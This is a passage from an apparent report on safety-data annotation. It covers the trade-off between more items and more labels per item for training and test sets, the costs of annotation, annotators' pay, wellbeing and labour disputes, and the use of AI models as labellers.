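The best split between more items and more labels per item can be different for training sets and test sets. Some labelling mistakes cancel out in training, while test sets are used to judge which of two classifiers is better or how closely a classifier matches what people think. Most of the recent research is about test sets.

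### Training sets

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis published an early comparison in 2008, which Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010) extended in *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*. They hid the true labels of eight standard datasets, none of them about harmful content, and simulated annotators who gave the right answer with a fixed probability. They then trained decision trees, a simple type of classifier, and compared spending further money on labelling new items once with spending it on more labels for existing items.

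On a mushroom dataset, relabelling existing items worked better than labelling new ones when annotators were right 60% of the time and 100 items already had labels. Labelling new items worked better when annotators were right 80% of the time and 50 items already had labels, because relabelling soon made those labels almost perfect, but 50 items were too few to teach the classifier much more.

Safety annotators are probably closer to the second case. Even if every disagreement on the borderline AIMS prompts came from an independent mistake, each annotator would be right about 87% of the time.

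Relabelling is also worthwhile when items are expensive to obtain. Suppose an item costs as much as three labels. An item with one label then costs 4 units, and an item with five labels costs 8, so on a fixed budget, a team that collects five labels per item instead of one gets half as many items. If items were free, it would get only a fifth as many. Ipeirotis and colleagues tested these costs with annotators who were right 60% of the time. Majority votes beat single labels on seven of the eight datasets and tied on the other.

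When a harm is rare, finding an example takes much more labelling than relabelling it. Even with the largest gain that OpenAI reported from active learning, people would have to label about 114 prompts to find each example of self-harm. Labelling that example twice more would add less than 2% to the number of labels.

#### Fine-tuned language models

Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, tested the trade-off with labels from real annotators. They trained three models, ranging from a simple word-based one to a language model with 750 million parameters, and gave each a budget of 12,000 labels. The table shows average scores, and its last column is a best case that ignores the budget.

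| Task | 12,000 items, one label each | 4,000 items, three labels each | 10,000 items, two more labels on 1,000 of them | 12,000 items with gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Question answering | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 | 30.1 |

Three labels per item gave the worst result on every task with every model. The last column helps explain why. For offensive language, replacing all 12,000 single labels with gold labels would add only half a point, so the small gain from cleaner labels did not make up for having a third as many items.

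Some of the differences are small. For offensive language, scores varied by about 0.5 points between training runs, so the 0.1-point gain from relabelling 1,000 items could easily be due to chance. The benefit of selective relabelling is clearer across all four tasks together.

A budget can also be split between cheap, noisy labels and a smaller number of better ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, assumed that a good label costs ten times as much as a noisy one. When the budget covered at most 64 good labels, buying only noisy ones worked best. A mixture worked best when the budget covered several hundred good labels, and buying only good ones worked best above about 1,000. The noisy labels came from a small language model, so these thresholds may not carry over to a mixture of crowdworkers and experts.

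#### Training on soft labels

The experiments above score a classifier against one correct answer. A developer who wants a classifier to predict how people's votes would split needs more labels per item. Kohli (2026) trained classifiers on soft labels from different numbers of annotators in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*. One experiment used DICES-990, with up to 58 labels per conversation.

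Kohli measured how closely the classifier's predicted split matched the real one, and whether the classifier was more uncertain about the conversations that divided people most. The table shows how much of the total improvement over majority-vote training each number of labels achieved.

| Labels per conversation | Matching the vote split | Recognising divisive conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 62% |
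| 5 | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 97% | 90% |
| 58 | 100% | 100% |

Three labels per item give most of the first improvement, but a project that wants to send divisive items to human moderators has reason to collect 10 or 20. Label smoothing, an alternative that needs no extra labels, softens every training label by the same amount. In Kohli's main experiment, where the classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another, label smoothing brought the predicted splits closer to the real ones but did not help the classifier recognise which items were divisive.

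Kohli kept the number of items fixed, so the results don't show whether extra items would have been a better use of the money. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) compared the two using data on emotions in conversation, where the task was to predict a panel's votes after seeing some of them. Spreading the budget across items beat concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 budget settings, and the difference was significant in 14. The second extra vote on an item improved predictions by less than 40% as much as the first.

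### Ranking classifiers with one label per item

People who build test sets often collect several labels per item to get a less noisy gold label. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved that this is usually wasteful if the aim is to find the better of two classifiers.

In their setting, each item has one correct yes-or-no label, and each annotator is more likely than not to give it. The team draws items at random, takes a majority vote of the labels on each and picks the classifier that matches more of the votes. The researchers prove that, for a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better classifier. The proof does not cover small budgets, but they checked nearly five billion combinations of smaller values and found that one label was consistently best.

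A simple calculation shows why. Let q be the chance that a label is right and ε the true difference in accuracy between the classifiers. If mistakes are independent, the difference on the test set will on average be

(2q − 1) × ε

With annotators who are right 70% of the time, the expected difference is 0.4ε. A majority vote of three is right 78.4% of the time, which raises the expected difference to 0.568ε, or 1.42 times as much. The same money could instead buy single labels for three times as many items. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so this would improve the comparison by a factor of √3, or 1.73.

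For any q, three votes multiply the expected difference by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. At 70% accuracy, a test set of 1,000 items with one label each is about as informative as 496 items with three labels each, which would need 1,488 labels. This calculation compares bounds on the chance of error, and the bound might be looser for one design than for the other. The full proof therefore uses Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which the chance of a wrong choice falls as the test set grows.

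Evidence from machine translation also favours more items over more labels per item. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) used almost 140,000 ratings by professional translators to simulate repeated evaluations of the same systems. For a fixed budget, they recommend one rating per item. They also recommend that the same person rate every system's output for a given input, so that a lenient rater doesn't give one system an advantage. A team comparing the safety of several assistants could likewise have one person rate all the assistants' replies to a given prompt. The researchers warn, however, that the best number of ratings per item may differ for other tasks.

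#### Conditions on the theorem

The theorem is about ranking classifiers, but single labels give a poor estimate of a classifier's accuracy. If annotators are right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, an 85% accurate classifier will match only 64% of single labels and about 70% of three-person votes. Someone who knew the annotators' accuracy could correct for this, but Dorner and Hardt accept that several labels per item may be worthwhile when the exact figure matters more than the ranking.

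The theorem also assumes that new items cost almost nothing. By the calculation above, three labels per item become the better choice at 70% accuracy once an item costs about as much as one label. At 90%, an item has to cost about as much as four labels. Prompts written by hand to attack a model could easily cost that much.

Labelling mistakes must not favour the worse classifier. Suppose the better classifier alone is right on 10% of items and the worse one alone is right on 4%, so the true gap is 6 percentage points. If labels are right 60% of the time on the first group and 80% on the second, single labels will put the worse classifier 0.4 points ahead on average. A larger test set would make this wrong result more certain, but a majority vote of five labels per item would put the better classifier 0.1 points ahead. Labels could favour the worse classifier in this way if it had learned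 the annotators' mistakes, such as flagging every quotation that contains a slur. A related assumption is that voting does not improve the labels mainly on items that the better classifier gets right.

Finally, this theory defines the correct label as the one that most of the annotator pool would choose. If the gold label should instead follow an expert's reading of a policy, the majority may be wrong, and more votes would only confirm the mistake. In DICES-350, the majority was often wrong by the experts' standard. Dorner and Hardt recommend collecting several labels on a small sample to find such problems and improve the instructions before labelling the full test set once.

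### Measuring the spread of opinion

A different approach treats the split in people's votes as the correct answer. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated how best to divide a budget when comparing two models, A and B:

1. They fitted a statistical distribution to a real dataset to describe how votes split on its items.
2. They drew N items from this distribution and K human answers for each.
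3. They drew K answers per item from model A, which had the same split as the human annotators, and K from model B, whose split was partly random noise. The noise made up 30% of B's split in the main results.
4. They scored both models against the human answers, repeated the process 1,000 times and tested whether A was significantly better.

The researchers tested budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels and values of K from 1 to 500, using the Kumar toxicity dataset, DICES-350, D3CODE and two sets of labels on tweets about jobs. The table gives the smallest budget that produced a significant result and the best K at that budget. Accuracy compares majority votes, and total variation compares the full splits of labels.

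| Dataset | Accuracy: labels needed | Accuracy: best K | Total variation: labels needed | Total variation: best K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES-350 | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3CODE | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough on at least one measure, usually with more than 10 labels per item. An earlier study of numerical ratings, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), also found that even 5 to 10 ratings per item were often too few and that as many as 100 could help.

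The figure of 1,000 labels needs caution because, at 120 labels per item, it covers only about eight comments. Eight are enough in the simulation because model B is worse in the same way on every item. A real classifier might fail only on veiled threats or on insults in one dialect, and a sample of eight comments would probably contain neither. The researchers have not yet tested their recommendations by collecting new data.

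The best K also depends on the statistical method. When the researchers looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the lowest p-value, the best K for total variation on the three safety datasets was between 5 and 7.

#### How the two results fit together

Dorner and Hardt ask which classifier gives the one correct answer more often, whereas Pandita and colleagues mainly ask which model better reflects the range of human answers. When Pandita and colleagues use majority-vote accuracy instead, their best K is 1 or 2 on all three safety datasets, much as the theorem predicts. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, likewise recommend more items for measuring accuracy and more annotators per item for measuring the range of opinion.

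Suppose 40% of people would call a reply unsafe. One classifier gives it a score of 0.4 and another 0.05. Both would label the reply safe at a threshold of 0.5, so they are equally accurate, but only the first score reflects how many people object. A project needs many labels to measure that share, because the standard error of the estimate is about 28 percentage points with three labels, 15 with ten and 7 with fifty.

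However, a project can rank two classifiers by their scores without measuring the split on each item. It can take the squared difference between each score and a single label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe), average over many items, and prefer the classifier with the lower average. For the reply above, the expected squared difference is 0.24 for the better score of 0.4 and about 0.36 for the score of 0.05. If new items are free and labels are independent, one label per item is again the most efficient choice. The simulation in *Forest vs Tree* doesn't cover this case, because its models give K separate answers instead of a score. A project still needs many labels per item to find out which items are contested.

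The best K also depends on the number of answer options. In simulations where some categories were more common than others, the best K for accuracy rose from 1 with two categories to 10 with five and 80 with twelve. Each annotator chose one category per item, so this result applies to forms that ask for a single type of harm. A form with a separate yes-or-no question for each harm consists of two-answer questions, which the theorem covers.

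### Annotators who label many items

The theorem and the *Forest vs Tree* simulation treat each label as an independent draw, as if a new person had given it. In practice, one person labels many items, so an unusually strict annotator can affect a large part of a test set. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with a multi-level bootstrap. A bootstrap creates many artificial datasets by drawing from a real one. The multi-level version draws annotators as well as items and keeps each annotator's answers linked.

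In the toxicity dataset, the same five people judged each batch of 20 comments. Showing that one model was more accurate than another took 500 labels in a simulation that ignored this batching, but 2,500 when the simulation kept the batches together. For other measures, the number of labels needed at least doubled in most cases. One label per item was still best for accuracy.

On DICES-350, detecting a significant difference in accuracy between the models took 5,000 labels with or without the correction, but the correction raised the p-value from 0.019 to 0.045. When the difference between the models was smaller, the uncorrected simulation required 25,000 labels, and the corrected one found no significant difference even with 50,000.

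The study also complicates the advice to use one label per item for accuracy, because the best K was 40 on DICES-350 and 100 on D3CODE. The theorem still holds, since it covers classifiers that give one fixed answer. In the simulation, each model's answer is a majority vote of K noisy answers, so a higher K makes both the models' answers and the gold labels more consistent. The advice is therefore safest for ordinary classifiers and less certain for chatbots whose answers vary from one run to the next.

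Hiring more people and giving each of them fewer items reduces the problem without adding labels. Survey statisticians often estimate the effect with the formula

effective labels = labels / [1 + (items per person − 1) × r]

where r is the correlation between one person's errors on different items. If r is 0.05, 2,500 labels are worth about 725 independent ones when each person judges 50 items, and about 1,720 when each judges 10. The loss is smaller when comparing two classifiers on the same labels, because a strict annotator affects both of their scores.

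### Buying extra labels only where they help

A project can vary K between items. The simplest adaptive scheme collects two labels per item and collects a third only if they differ. The result is always the same as a majority vote of three, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. With annotators who are right 70% of the time, the scheme uses 2.42 labels per item on average, 19% fewer than three. One label per item is still better for ranking two classifiers, by the calculation used for the theorem.

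The scheme is less useful for finding contested items. If 40% of the annotator pool would call an item unsafe, the first two annotators will agree 52% of the time, and in those cases the labels won't show that the item is contested.

Ipeirotis and colleagues found that repeatedly buying labels for the items with the most evenly split votes works badly. An item with 600 votes for "unsafe" and 400 for "safe" keeps getting new labels because its votes are split, even though the majority is no longer in doubt. Meanwhile, an item on which the first three annotators made the same mistake gets no more labels because they agree.

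Their alternative estimates the chance that the current majority is wrong. Assuming every possible split in the annotator pool was equally likely beforehand, this chance is about 31% after a 2–1 vote, 6% after a 3–0 vote and almost zero after a 600–400 vote. The next label goes to the item whose majority is most likely to be wrong. This produced better labels than giving every item the same number of labels.

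A trained classifier can also help choose which items to relabel. In the selective version of their experiment, Chen and colleagues labelled 10,000 items once, trained a model on them and collected two more labels for each of the 1,000 items whose labels the model fit worst. On the sentiment task, about 57% of the labels chosen this way were wrong. On offensive language, a medium-sized model scored 81.6 with this method and 80.9 when the 1,000 items were chosen at random. In a further test on sentiment, the best use of the budget was to label 8,000 items and relabel 2,000 of them.

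Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, took the opposite approach and cancelled labels that seemed unnecessary. Their system estimates how likely an annotator is to disagree with the eventual majority, using signs such as an ambiguous image or a long shift without a break. If disagreement is likely, it cancels the assignment before the annotator sees the item. In simulations on two large image datasets, it removed 35% of the repeat labels and left more than 99.9% of the majority votes unchanged.

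This could save money on questions of fact, such as whether an image shows a pedestrian. For safety labels, it could systematically remove the views of any group that often disagrees with the majority.

A safety project could instead label every item once, then buy 10 or 20 more labels for each item that annotators are likely to disagree on. These might be items that a classifier scores near 0.5 or items on subjects that tend to divide demographic groups. The project should also buy the same number of extra labels for each item in a small random sample, to estimate how many contested items the selection missed. Because the selected items are more divisive than the rest, the project should calculate agreement and accuracy for the whole dataset from the random sample, or give the selected items less weight.

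### Choosing by purpose

The numbers below are starting points for a pilot. They apply when labels are yes-or-no and there are enough annotators that no one person judges a large share of the items.

| Purpose | Labels per item | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier to apply a policy, with fairly reliable annotators | 1, plus extra labels on likely mistakes | Chen and colleagues |
| Train on very noisy labels, or on items that are expensive to find | 3 to 5 or more | Ipeirotis and colleagues |
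| Train a classifier to recognise items that divide people | 10 to 20 | Kohli |
| Rank classifiers by accuracy, with cheap items | 1 | Dorner and Hardt |
| Rank classifiers by accuracy, with expensive items | 3 or more | Calculation from Dorner and Hardt's bound |
| Report how accurate a classifier is | Several, at least on a random sample | Dorner and Hardt |
| Measure how opinion splits on each item | More than 10, on enough items to cover each type of harm | Pandita and colleagues |

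## What careful human annotation costs

The number of labels per item multiplies most of the other costs of annotation. The annotators' total earnings are

pay = N × K × t × w

where t is the time each label takes, in hours, and w is the hourly wage. Take 10,000 items, one minute per label and $15 an hour, values chosen only for illustration. Each label costs 25 cents, so three annotators per item cost $7,500 and ten cost $25,000. Suppose the form also asks a yes-or-no question about each of 14 harm categories, as the BeaverTails form did, and each question takes five seconds. A label then takes 130 seconds and costs about 54 cents, which raises the totals to $16,250 and about $54,200.

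Overheads come on top:

total = pay × m × (1 + a) / (1 − r) + F

Here, m is what the client pays for each dollar that annotators receive, a is the share of labels that auditors check, r is the share that the project rejects and pays someone to redo, and F is the cost of recruiting and training the annotators.

*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (For m, 茄子, 2026) reports that Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train AI models, pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. Its clients therefore pay roughly $1.50 for every dollar the contractors earn. The table uses that ratio and the BeaverTails rates for audits (10% of labels) and recruitment (70 of 200 candidates). It also assumes that annotators redo 10% of the labels and that the project needs 20 annotators, with one paid hour of screening per candidate and ten paid hours of training per annotator.

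| Running total for 10,000 items | 3 annotators per item | 10 annotators per item |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, with 14 category questions | $16,250 | $54,200 |
| Adding the labelling company's share | $24,400 | $81,300 |
| Adding audits and repeated work | $29,800 | $99,300 |
| Adding screening and training | $35,600 | $105,100 |

Overheads roughly double the bill, and the real figure would probably be higher because auditors tend to earn more than annotators. A project can cut its costs by refusing to pay for rejected labels, but that shifts the cost to the annotators.

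One minute per label is also a low estimate for long texts. In January 2023, TIME reported on a team in Kenya that labelled text for OpenAI through a contractor called Sama. Workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama put the number at 70, or nearly eight minutes each. At three minutes per label, the simplest budget rises from $7,500 to $22,500.

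A small dataset can cost as much as a large one. DICES-350 has 350 conversations, but 123 people each judged all of them. If each judgement took a minute plus five seconds for each of the 16 safety questions, the wages at $15 an hour would be about $25,100. Collecting ten simple labels for each of 10,000 items would cost almost the same.

### How languages and groups multiply the total

Each extra language needs its own annotators, and so does each demographic group that a project wants to compare. The table shows what some designs for a diverse project would cost at 54 cents per label, before overheads. The 30 groups are those in DIVE.

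| Design for 10,000 items | Labels | Annotators' pay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 annotators, one language | 30,000 | $16,250 |
| 3 annotators in each of three languages | 90,000 | $48,750 |
| 1 annotator from each of 30 groups | 300,000 | $162,500 |
| 5 annotators from each of 30 groups | 1,500,000 | $812,500 |
| 5 annotators from each of 30 groups in three regions | 4,500,000 | $2.4 million |

If a project bought the group labels for only 500 sensitive items, five annotators from each of the 30 groups would cost about $40,600.

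Working in several languages adds costs that are not in the table. For Pluralis, Parrish and colleagues used native speakers instead of machine translation, because the wrong level of politeness can change how offensive a prompt is. They set aside 3,811 prompts for human labelling, but 1,800 of those are 600 Singaporean prompts repeated in English, Malay and Tamil.

The team saved money by collecting one reply from each model per prompt. In an earlier pilot, it had collected three replies from the same model to each of 150 prompts and asked experts whether they deserved the same label. Depending on the country and language, the experts gave all three replies the same safety label for 80–97% of prompts and the same cultural appropriateness label for 72–83%. The team valued a wider range of prompts over repeated replies. This is reasonable for a first version, though at the lower end of those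 ranges a single reply misrepresents the model fairly often.

### What annotators earn and clients pay

Pay for work on AI training data ranges from under $2 to several hundred dollars an hour. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews, mostly with people who write prompts or rate replies. Many of them worked for Outlier, a platform owned by the labelling company Scale AI. In Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024), the doctoral student Zach Robertson describes writing reasoning questions for OpenAI. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who found work through Mercor. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) covers the highest-paid work.

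| Work | Pay per hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI, Kenya, 2021–22 | About $1.32–2 | TIME |
| Labelling BeaverTails, China, 2023 | About $7–9 | Ji and colleagues |
| Rating chatbot replies for Outlier, UK, from December 2024 | $15 | AlgorithmWatch |
| Writing tasks advertised to Katya | From $45 | 凤凰网 |
| Writing reasoning questions for OpenAI | $100 | Stanford HAI |
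| Legal work advertised to attorneys, October 2026 | $400 | PYMNTS |

Robertson noticed that graphic material tends to go to the worst-paid workers, while writing abstract questions that only experts can write pays well. Safety projects sometimes need both kinds of work, for example when someone has to judge whether a reply would help a person make a chemical weapon. At $100 an hour, the work budgeted at $7,500 would cost $50,000.

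The advertised rate can also overstate what people earn. One Outlier worker in Brighton spent 36 hours on paid tasks and 12 on unpaid training, so a $15 rate came to at most $11.25 per hour worked. Others estimated that their hourly pay, counting unpaid time, was about $4 in Portugal, under $5 in the US and $7 in Germany. These are individuals' own estimates, but AlgorithmWatch also quotes a 2022 study in which platform workers in the Global South averaged 22.7 hours a week, 7.8 of them unpaid. Paying for the unpaid hours at the same rate would raise a client's wage bill by about half.

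Clients often pay much more than the worker receives. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times the workers' take-home pay reported by TIME. Sama said that workers could earn more than TIME's figures and that the price also covered managers, quality checks and premises. Mercor's contractors keep a larger share. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) says Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. Mercor's recruitment page *AI Trainer Salary* gives an average of $31 an hour, at which $133 is a little over four hours' pay.

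Contractors' share of revenue may shrink. According to 茄子, Mercor expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. If contractors' pay remained the only large direct cost, it would fall to about 44 cents of each dollar of revenue. Mercor also plans to change what it sells, so the forecast doesn't necessarily mean lower hourly pay.

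### Harm to annotators

The text that Sama's workers read for OpenAI included descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder, torture and self-harm. One man told TIME he had recurring visions after reading one passage. Workers described the counselling sessions as rare and unhelpful, which Sama disputed. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months earlier than planned.

The strongest clinical evidence concerns people who moderated Facebook posts in Kenya, also for Sama, and later sued Sama's client, Meta. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that a doctor had diagnosed more than 140 of them with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. The doctor assessed them for the lawsuit, without a comparison group, and the moderators had watched videos as well as read text. Developers therefore can't use the diagnoses to estimate what share of text annotators will become ill, but the diagnoses do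 show how serious the harm can be.

Harm can also cost the company money. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by about 11,250 current and former US moderators, an average of roughly $4,600 each before legal fees.

People doing general crowdwork can come across disturbing material without warning. Turkopticon, a worker-run organisation for people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, told Robertson's group about someone who had to classify images of suicide without guidance or a chance to consent. Some annotators depend on this income and feel unable to turn down the work, especially when it is their best-paid option.

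#### Protections and what they cost

Welo Data and DesiCrew, which supplied most of the paid Pluralis annotators, have different measures to protect annotators' wellbeing. Welo Data asks people to opt in to sensitive content, lets them withdraw at any time without penalty, manages their hours and runs a confidential 24-hour helpline. DesiCrew interviews candidates about their resilience, limits screen time, rotates tasks and provides in-house counsellors. It also has a system for reporting grievances without retaliation.

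Some of these measures are cheap. A paid ten-minute break in every hour raises the wage bill by 20%, from $16,250 to $19,500 in the worked budget. Halving each person's daily exposure without extending the schedule would take 40 annotators instead of 20 and add about $5,800 for screening and training.

Screening for resilience and allowing people to opt out may also affect the labels. If the people most upset by threats or sexual violence leave the annotator pool, those who remain may rate such material as less harmful. A project could check for this by comparing the early labels of people who left with those of people who stayed.

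Vendors' descriptions of their programmes are not evidence that the programmes work, but blurring images has some experimental support. Das, Dang and Lease tested several ways of doing it with Mechanical Turk workers in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (2020). Designs that let workers reveal parts of an image as needed reduced the emotional impact without making them slower or less accurate. The experiment used short tasks, so it doesn't show whether blurring prevents illness over months of full-time work. Written descriptions of abuse are also much harder to blur than images.

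Robertson's group also recommended blurring, along with clear warnings about each assignment and the option to move to less toxic work. It suggested that annotators might feel more in control when they write prompts to provoke a model than when they sort through content they are given. This seems plausible, although writing abusive prompts all day still requires annotators to think about abuse.

#### Lawsuits and organising

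In the US, the main disputes over AI training work have been about pay and job security. AlgorithmWatch describes three cases in California against Scale AI:

- **October 2024:** a suit claimed that Scale AI, Outlier and a recruitment company called HireArt had dismissed more than 500 workers without the required 60 days' notice.
- **December 2024:** a former contractor, Steve McKinney, alleged that the company wrongly classified workers as independent contractors and paid him only part of a promised $25 an hour.
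- **January 2025:** a San Diego annotator alleged that the company had withheld overtime pay and money for rest periods.

Workers also complain about surveillance. Outlier uses on-screen timers that workers pause for toilet breaks, and Katya had to install monitoring software before starting at Mercor. In October 2026, Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026) covered accusations that Scale AI had spied on its AI trainers.

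Annotators who work from home find it hard to organise because they rarely know each other, and confidentiality agreements stop many of them from discussing the job. Organising is easier for those who share an office. In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok or ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form an African content moderators' union. In the US, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published by AWU-CWA (a union at Google's parent company) and the campaign group TechEquity, lists low wages, unpaid and inadequate training, and a lack of mental health protection among data workers' complaints.

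Poor working conditions can affect the labels as well as the annotators. Outlier workers told AlgorithmWatch that some tasks were too long for the time allowed and that they were paid a reduced rate, or nothing, if they ran over. Such terms give annotators good reason to skim long conversations.

### Why quality is harder to scale than volume

A project can double its output by doubling its workforce, but careful labels also depend on a shared understanding of the policy, which takes longer to build. At the BeaverTails acceptance rate, a project needs about 570 candidates to recruit 200 annotators. If auditors work at the same speed as annotators and check 10% of the labels, it also needs 20 auditors, who have to agree with one another about borderline items. Two auditors can settle a disagreement by talking, but 20 are likely to need their own training, written precedents and someone to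 check their work.

Recruitment is even harder for rare languages and specialist subjects. In the study of reclaimed slurs, 21 of 54 people finished labelling. At that rate, a project would need about 77 willing community members to get 30 complete sets of labels.

#### Turnover

Training an annotator costs the same whether they stay for a week or a year. In the worked budget with three annotators per item, each annotator gets ten hours of training and then labels for about 54 hours, so training adds 18% to the paid time. If they left after two eight-hour days of labelling, it would add 63%. The Brighton worker did 12 hours of unpaid training for 36 hours of paid work, which is 33%.

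Labelling companies often run projects in ways that increase turnover. Katya's first Mercor project had several hundred people writing prompts, ideal answers and detailed marking criteria. It stopped two days after she joined, and a manager cancelled it a few days later. Her next offer was for a different task, rating real chatbot conversations, and the induction meeting began 45 minutes after she signed the contract, on a Sunday evening. Cancelling a project at short notice saves the client money but wastes the annotators' practice with its rules. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist who studies data work, told AlgorithmWatch that what people learn on one project is mostly useless on the next.

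The written policy leaves out some of that knowledge. An annotator who has attended several calibration sessions may remember why the team decided that a particular joke was acceptable. A replacement who has only the written rules could reasonably decide the opposite, and the dataset's labels would then follow two versions of the policy. A project can limit this problem by recording each decision with an example and giving newcomers some items that former annotators have already labelled.

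#### Changes to the policy

A new rule can make old labels wrong, and the cost of fixing them depends on the type of change. If a developer wants to separate non-consensual intimate images from other sexual content, annotators need to revisit only the items already marked as sexual. If those are 5% of the 10,000 items, relabelling each one three times costs about $810 in wages.

Expanding the policy is more expensive. If a developer decides that subtle encouragement of dieting now counts as self-harm, any item that annotators previously marked harmless might need a new label. Checking every item again costs the full $16,250. Searching with a classifier is cheaper, but one trained under the old rule may miss the items that need to change. Annotators also have to unlearn the old rule, so they may agree less for a while.

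Detailed labels make some policy changes cheaper. A project that recorded quoted hate speech separately, as OpenAI did, could start banning it without having annotators reread the items. The extra category questions cost $8,750 in the three-annotator budget, so they would pay for themselves if they prevented one complete relabelling.

### Annotation beside developers' other costs

These sums are tiny for the largest developers. OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, including roughly $19 billion on research and development, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). That is about $65,000 a minute, so the $105,100 budget with ten annotators per item equals less than two minutes of spending. Even if overheads doubled its wage cost, the design with 4.5 million labels would equal about 75 minutes of spending.

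Computing power costs much more than annotation. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion (70%) on computing. The remaining $2.9 billion had to cover labelling, staff and all other expenses. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company plans to spend much more on computing.

Developers spend heavily on human data overall, but most of this work appears to be about making models more capable. Mercor alone took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that make large AI models, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Manu Sharma says in Cognitive Revolution's *The Data Factory* that each leading Western developer spends more than $1 billion a year on training data, though he runs the data company Labelbox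 and may have reason to quote a high figure. Even $1 billion would have been only about 3% of OpenAI's spending in 2025. *A Stargate for Data*, by willdepue, puts spending across all vendors at roughly $7 billion a year.

Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* reaches a very different result, estimating that data labelling cost 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. It compares the total revenue of several large labelling companies with the computing cost of the final training runs for a handful of models. The computing figure leaves out failed experiments, data centres and the cost of running the models for users, while the revenue may include labelling for customers who weren't training those models. The estimate shows that human data is a large part of the cost of an extra training run, but a developer's whole budget is the better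 measure of whether it can afford careful safety labels.

Zhu and Kang's smaller example is closer to the situation of academic researchers. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, cost $360 in computing to train. They estimate that its 600 training examples would have cost about $60,000 at $100 each. A university group that fine-tunes a small safety classifier can likewise start from an existing pretrained model but has to pay for new labels.

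The Stanford group that studied annotators' working conditions could claim up to $1,000 in expenses. That would pay for about 1,850 of the 54-cent labels, or three each for 615 items, with nothing left for training or audits.

Fixed costs are also a problem for small languages because they don't shrink with the dataset. The $5,800 for screening and training adds 58 cents per item to a set of 10,000, but $47 per prompt to the 123 Urdu prompts that Pluralis set aside for human labelling. Although Pluralis had co-authors from Google and Microsoft, its partners in Taiwan, Pakistan and Bangladesh relied on volunteers. Volunteers make such datasets possible, but they are often students or colleagues of the researchers, which narrows the annotator pool. AI annotators can also lower the wage bill, but projects still have to pay speakers of the language to check the labels.

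## Using AI models as annotators

An AI annotator is usually a general-purpose language model prompted with a written policy and an item to label. Projects differ mainly in which items they leave to people and whether people see the model's label before giving their own.

### Dividing the work between models and people

The simplest approach is to have one model label the whole dataset. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of how safely models reply in South Asian languages, GPT-4o labelled replies as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous, using definitions and examples in its prompt. Eighteen bilingual annotators then labelled 3,000 replies, a 5% sample balanced across harm categories, languages and models. Their guidelines mirrored the prompt, so the check tested how well GPT-4o applied the policy, not whether the policy was good. The average kappa was 0.64, and it rose only to 0.67 when near misses,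 such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe", counted as partial agreement. This small rise weakly supports the paper's interpretation that many of the disagreements were borderline cases.

Other projects combine labels from several models. Wang and colleagues gave each of their 97,696 election posts to six models, with definitions of five categories, and required a true-or-false answer for each category. For each category, they took the majority vote of the three models that best matched the crowdworkers' labels on 1,000 of the posts.

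| Annotator | Cost per 1,000 posts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.05 | 1 minute |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.09 | 1.7 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | $0.17 | 2.2 minutes |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | $0.97 | 3.3 minutes |
| GPT-4o | $1.43 | 1.5 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $8.97 | 30 minutes |
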